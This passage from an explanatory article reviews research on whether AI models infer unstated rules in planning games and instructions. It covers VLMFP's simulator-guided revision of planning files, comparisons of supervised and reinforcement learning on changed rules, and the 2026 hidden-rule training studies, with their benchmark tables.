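3. The system generates random sequences of moves and compares what the files allow with what the simulator predicts, using the exploration-walk score.
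4. GPT-4o learns which moves the two disagreed about, works through a list of questions about its files, and revises them.

The cycle ends when the files and the simulator agree completely and the planning program finds a valid plan, or after four rounds.

Suppose GPT-4o left the wall rule out of its files for the 3-by-3 grid. The files would allow a move to the right from the starting square, but the simulator would predict a collision, so GPT-4o would receive feedback that the move should fail. This works only if the simulator's predictions are correct. They were correct in 85.5% of tests on boards with familiar graphics and 87.8% on boards with new ones. On mazes with new graphics, 96.8% were correct, compared with 63.0% for GPT-4o with one worked example.

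To test the whole system, the researchers had it write rules from one board and then reused the domain file on 100 new boards. They did this with 15 starting boards per game. In the best baseline, GPT-4o also received the simulator's description but never revised its files. The table shows the percentage of boards solved:

| Game | Baseline, familiar graphics | VLMFP, familiar graphics | Baseline, new graphics | VLMFP, new graphics |
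|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 88.1 | 95.2 | 77.1 | 81.1 |
| Maze | 87.5 | 88.7 | 74.9 | 82.8 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 55.8 | 0.4 | 25.1 |
| Package | 0.0 | 75.2 | 19.0 | 53.4 |
| Printer | 7.2 | 58.7 | 22.1 | 61.0 |
| Overcooked | 1.1 | 46.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Average | 30.7 | 70.0 | 32.3 | 54.1 |

The average gain is large, but little of it concerns walls. Maze's description includes the wall rule, and GPT-4o's first files already solved most of the boards. The big improvements came in games with more complicated actions.

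The scores are also less precise than you would expect from 1,500 trials per game, because they depend on only 15 domain files. A single file that works on every board adds 6.7 points. This imprecision may explain why the baseline did better on new graphics than on familiar ones in Package and Printer, since unfamiliar pictures are unlikely to make the task easier.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. On familiar graphics, average success fell from 70.0% to 61.1% without simulator feedback, to 47.5% without the validity check, and to 30.7% without any revision. So most of the improvement over the baseline came from having GPT-4o revise its files, and simulator feedback added about nine points.

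### A rule the description leaves out

Package does have an unstated rule that models often got wrong when they planned directly. To open a package, the agent must stand in a neighbouring cell and face it. On familiar graphics, GPT-4o's first files solved no boards. After revision without simulator feedback, they solved 58.9% of boards, and with feedback they solved 75.2%. GPT-4o therefore seems to have supplied the missing conditions fairly often, even when it wasn't told that a move had failed.

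GPT-4o had some help, though, because the researchers gave it a template listing the variables each action uses. In their reference file, opening a package involves one position for the agent, another for the package, and a direction. A reader could guess much of the rule from those variables. The simulator did not have to infer the rule from the description, because it had trained on thousands of examples of the same game.

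All six test games were also training games. The tests with new boards and graphics therefore show that the simulator can recognise a game it knows in an unfamiliar form, but they do not show that training on several games helps it with a game it has not seen. Hao and colleagues report that the simulator generalised better as they added more varied games, boards and rules during development, but they give no figures.

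### Ice holes with new rules

FrozenLake provided a separate test of new rules. The researchers invented 15 rules for what happens at an ice hole, generated 20,000 examples of each, and trained a simulator on them. They then tested it on five other rules:

| Test rule | Closest training rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ice is wet, so a hole sends the agent two steps forward | A "lucky rocket" in the hole sends the agent two steps forward | 94.2% |
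| Holes teleport the agent to row 2, column 2 | Holes teleport the agent back to where it started | 99.0% |
| After a hole, the agent must repeat an action three times for it to work | After a hole, the agent must repeat all its actions three times | 76.1% |
| A lucky rocket sends the agent three steps forward | A lucky rocket sends the agent two steps forward | 59.2% |
| The agent freezes and its next action is skipped | None very close | 0% |

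The wet-ice rule has the same effect as a training rule and differs only in the reason given. The three-step rocket changes a single number, yet accuracy was 35 points lower, possibly because the simulator often moved the agent two steps, as it had learned to do in training. The published results don't break down its errors.

The simulator explained the freezing rule correctly in 71.1% of cases but never applied it. A score of exactly zero is suspicious, because the simulator had practised a partly similar rule, under which an agent must try an action twice and the first attempt does nothing. The grading may have contributed. In the simulator's other tests, a prediction counted only if it matched the expected text exactly. The published sample answers label each move as successful, unsuccessful or invalid, and none of those labels clearly describes a skipped move.

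The simulator works from a description of the game, so these results concern the use of stated rules. They also don't show how much the variety of training rules helped, because the researchers did not report results for a simulator trained on fewer rules.

The test gives some evidence about whether the simulator applies constraints where they don't hold. Under all five test rules, stepping into a hole doesn't end the game as it does in ordinary FrozenLake. The simulator could evidently drop the usual rule when told to, but the test included no ordinary boards, so a simulator that had learned to treat every hole as survivable would have scored the same.

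### Which block goes in first?

Hao and colleagues also tested VLMFP on a task called Assembly, in which a robot arm fits coloured blocks into a puzzle. The description states that some blocks must go in before others, but not which ones. The simulator has to work out the order from pictures of the starting position and the finished puzzle. In one example, its output listed the rules that the orange block must go in before the red nail and the brown block before the pink nail.

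The simulator's description of the puzzle was entirely correct 86.9% of the time on familiar appearances and 84.4% on new ones. The resulting plans succeeded 92.4% and 85.9% of the time. A plan can succeed even when the description contains a mistake, because some mistakes don't affect the plan.

Assembly comes closer to inference than the grid worlds do, because the text omits constraints that decide whether a plan works. However, knowing the unstated order of the blocks in one puzzle doesn't help the planner with the next. An understanding of how one block gets in another's way does carry over, and the simulator had 100,000 training examples from which to learn it.

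The task also has an unstated rule that the arm must be holding a block before it can turn or insert it. The simulator applied this rule correctly in the published example, but its training data had again included examples of the rule. The researchers trained a new simulator for Assembly instead of reusing the one from the grid worlds, so this result doesn't show transfer between domains either.

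### Why models cling to the rule they practised

The simulator learned through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for good answers it produces itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well each method prepares a model for a change of rules.

One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was finding a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested on relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

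| Task with the new rule | Starting model | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps the model got right. The damage from supervised training was much larger than the benefit of reinforcement learning, which was only about three points in the card game. Reinforcement learning couldn't undo the damage when it started from a model that had already had too much supervised training. The model kept applying the rule from training even though the prompt had replaced it.

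In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trace much of this harm to models ignoring the part of the prompt that never changed during training. They trained models on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with instructions that renamed the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4. A Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. When the researchers gave it the new instructions but had the game accept only the old commands, it succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was using the commands from training.

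The remedy was to vary that part. The researchers named the commands with random words, different in each training example, so that the model had to read the instructions to know what to write. These are the Qwen model's success rates:

| Training | Original commands | Three sets of new commands |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed commands | 98% | 0% |
| Supervised, varied commands | 91% | 84–92% |
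| Supervised, varied commands and written reasoning | 100% | 97–100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% |

The researchers chose the best version of each model using these same tests, so the figures are probably a little high. Still, the effect is so large that fixed prompts almost certainly caused most of the failure. VLMFP's simulator may have a similar weakness in the six original games. Each game's rules stayed the same, so the simulator could have learned them from the examples without using the description, whereas it needed the description to handle the 15 ice-hole rules.

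More recent evidence also suggests that the training data matter more than the choice of method. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that comparisons often give supervised training much less data. In their mathematics training, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each question, while supervised training normally used one correct answer. When the two methods each used about 138,000 attempts, supervised training did about as well as reinforcement learning on reasoning tests outside mathematics, and it did better when a tenth of the attempts came from a different model.

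One of those tests, ACP Bench, covers planning with actions. The original model scored 23.3, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.1. Supervised training on the reinforcement-trained model's answers scored higher, at 58.0, even with only one answer per question. The researchers think larger data sets help partly because they include rare solution methods that smaller sets leave out.

Varied training therefore seems to make models better at following new rules that the prompt states, but that doesn't mean they get better at noticing rules it leaves out. Even Lin and colleagues' Sokoban prompt tells the player to avoid walls.

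### Practice with hidden rules

*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning on Snake and a rotation game scored higher on Atari games it had never played. The improvement could come from reading the screen better or choosing moves more carefully, so it doesn't show that the model became better at inferring rules.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses games whose rules are deliberately hidden. The player draws a path across a grid, and an unstated rule determines which paths are acceptable. When a path is rejected, the game highlights the offending cells. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 games and tested it on 17 private games with other rules. The number of levels solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. The score, which uses nearly the same efficiency formula as ARC-AGI-3, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't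 improve.

It is not clear that Qwen3.8-27B became better at inference. In a separate test on eight games, the researchers gave models the true rules:

| Model | No help | General advice of the same length | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |

Opus 5's main problem was finding the rules, since it scored almost perfectly once it had them. Qwen did poorly even with the rules, so the training may have improved its play more than its ability to infer them.

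The gain from training was also small compared with the effect of extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off for training and for the test on the private games. With reasoning at its highest setting, the untrained Qwen model scored 6.4 on those games, while the trained model scored 5.4 without reasoning.

Four outside tests of rule inference and hypothesis testing provide better evidence. With reasoning switched on, training raised the average score by 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. The clearest gains were in deciphering invented codes (4.8 points) and choosing experiments that eliminate wrong hypotheses (2.3 points). These gains are modest, but they are in inference itself and on tasks unlike the training games.

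Rewarding good guesses about the rules is difficult. Ning and colleagues tried giving extra credit for hypotheses that the model still held at the end of a successful game, but this worked no better than rewarding the whole game equally. A model can also win with a wrong hypothesis, as Opus 4.7 did when it completed a level of ARC-AGI-3 while misunderstanding what a click did. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* describes final success or failure as an indirect and sparse signal for training an agent to explore.

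### Hidden numbers are not hidden rules

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 3,300 environments that withhold information. They turned mathematical problems with known solutions into practical tasks, such as ordering stock without knowing the demand for each product. The agent can look up information with tools, but each lookup uses one of its limited turns. An agent that does no better than a simple default strategy scores 0, and the best possible result with full information scores 1.

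The researchers compared three versions of the same problems:

| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem written out, one answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Many steps, numbers revealed | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Many steps, numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Hiding the numbers lowered the score by only 0.027 before training and 0.060 afterwards. Acting over many steps accounted for most of the original difficulty and most of the improvement. In one task, the untrained model spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three of seven periods, while the trained model planned for all seven.

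Training improved how the model gathered information in some cases. In one task, the untrained model acted after checking four of eight items, while the trained model checked all eight first. But the hidden demand for a product is an unstated fact, and an agent that knows to look for it does not have to do the harder work of realising that something is missing.

The model also gained less on problems that differed more from its training. After training on three types of problem, it gained 0.56 on new examples of those types and 0.63 on other optimisation problems, but only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that had a different structure or restricted lookups.

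### Instructions with hidden conditions

*ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on written instructions that leave some constraints implicit. For example, an instruction might ask for as many bullet points as a spider has legs, and the model has to work out that this means eight.

The researchers built each constraint as a graph of small steps, which could be facts to recall, calculations, or conditions to check. They then wrote the instruction in ordinary language and left out the intermediate results. Because they knew the graph, they could generate example reasoning for supervised training and check answers automatically for reinforcement learning. The reward combined three parts:

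```
reward = share of constraints satisfied
       + amount by which this share exceeds a stronger model's (0 if it doesn't)
       + score for the reasoning
```

If an answer satisfies four of five constraints and the stronger model's answer satisfies three, the first two parts come to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

The table shows how often versions of Qwen3-32B followed instructions successfully on the researchers' own test and on MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark of difficult conversations:

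| Training | ImpRIF test | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 44.2% |
| Supervised | 42.0% | 55.1% |
| Reinforcement | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 57.6% | 57.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone did not improve performance on MultiChallenge for the largest model or the two smaller ones the researchers trained. Supervised training improved it for all three. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, but the supervised examples also contained worked reasoning, which may account for the difference.

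ImpRIF's constraints are easier to notice than a missing wall rule. The instruction mentions the spider, which is a clue that there is something to work out, whereas a description that omits walls contains none. ImpRIF therefore trains a model to interpret indirect constraints, but not to look for constraints that a description omits.

### Could training just make models more cautious?

None of the 2026 projects that trained on hidden rules, numbers or conditions separately reports errors where a model obeys constraints that don't apply. Some of their tests would penalise such errors. ImpRIF includes constraints that depend on a condition, so a model that obeyed one when the condition was false could lose marks. In *Witness*, a player who obeys an imaginary rule may miss the only acceptable path. But the published scores combine these errors with missed constraints and ordinary mistakes.

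Training on incomplete descriptions can reward a shortcut. Suppose a developer deletes the wall rule from every description in a set of mazes, and walls block movement in 95% of them. A model that always goes around walls will be right about the rule 95% of the time without considering any evidence. It will have learned a good prior for ordinary mazes but will take needless detours in the other 5%. If walls block movement in every training maze, training does even less to teach the model to look for exceptions, much as Lin and colleagues' model could ignore command names that never changed.

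Making the rule hold in only half the mazes would remove the shortcut, but the model would need a way to distinguish the two kinds of maze. The developer could provide a visible cue, such as a different texture for crossable walls, or let the agent test a wall for a small penalty. The cue or the rule would also have to differ between training and testing. Otherwise, a model could do well by memorising that, for example, striped walls can be crossed.
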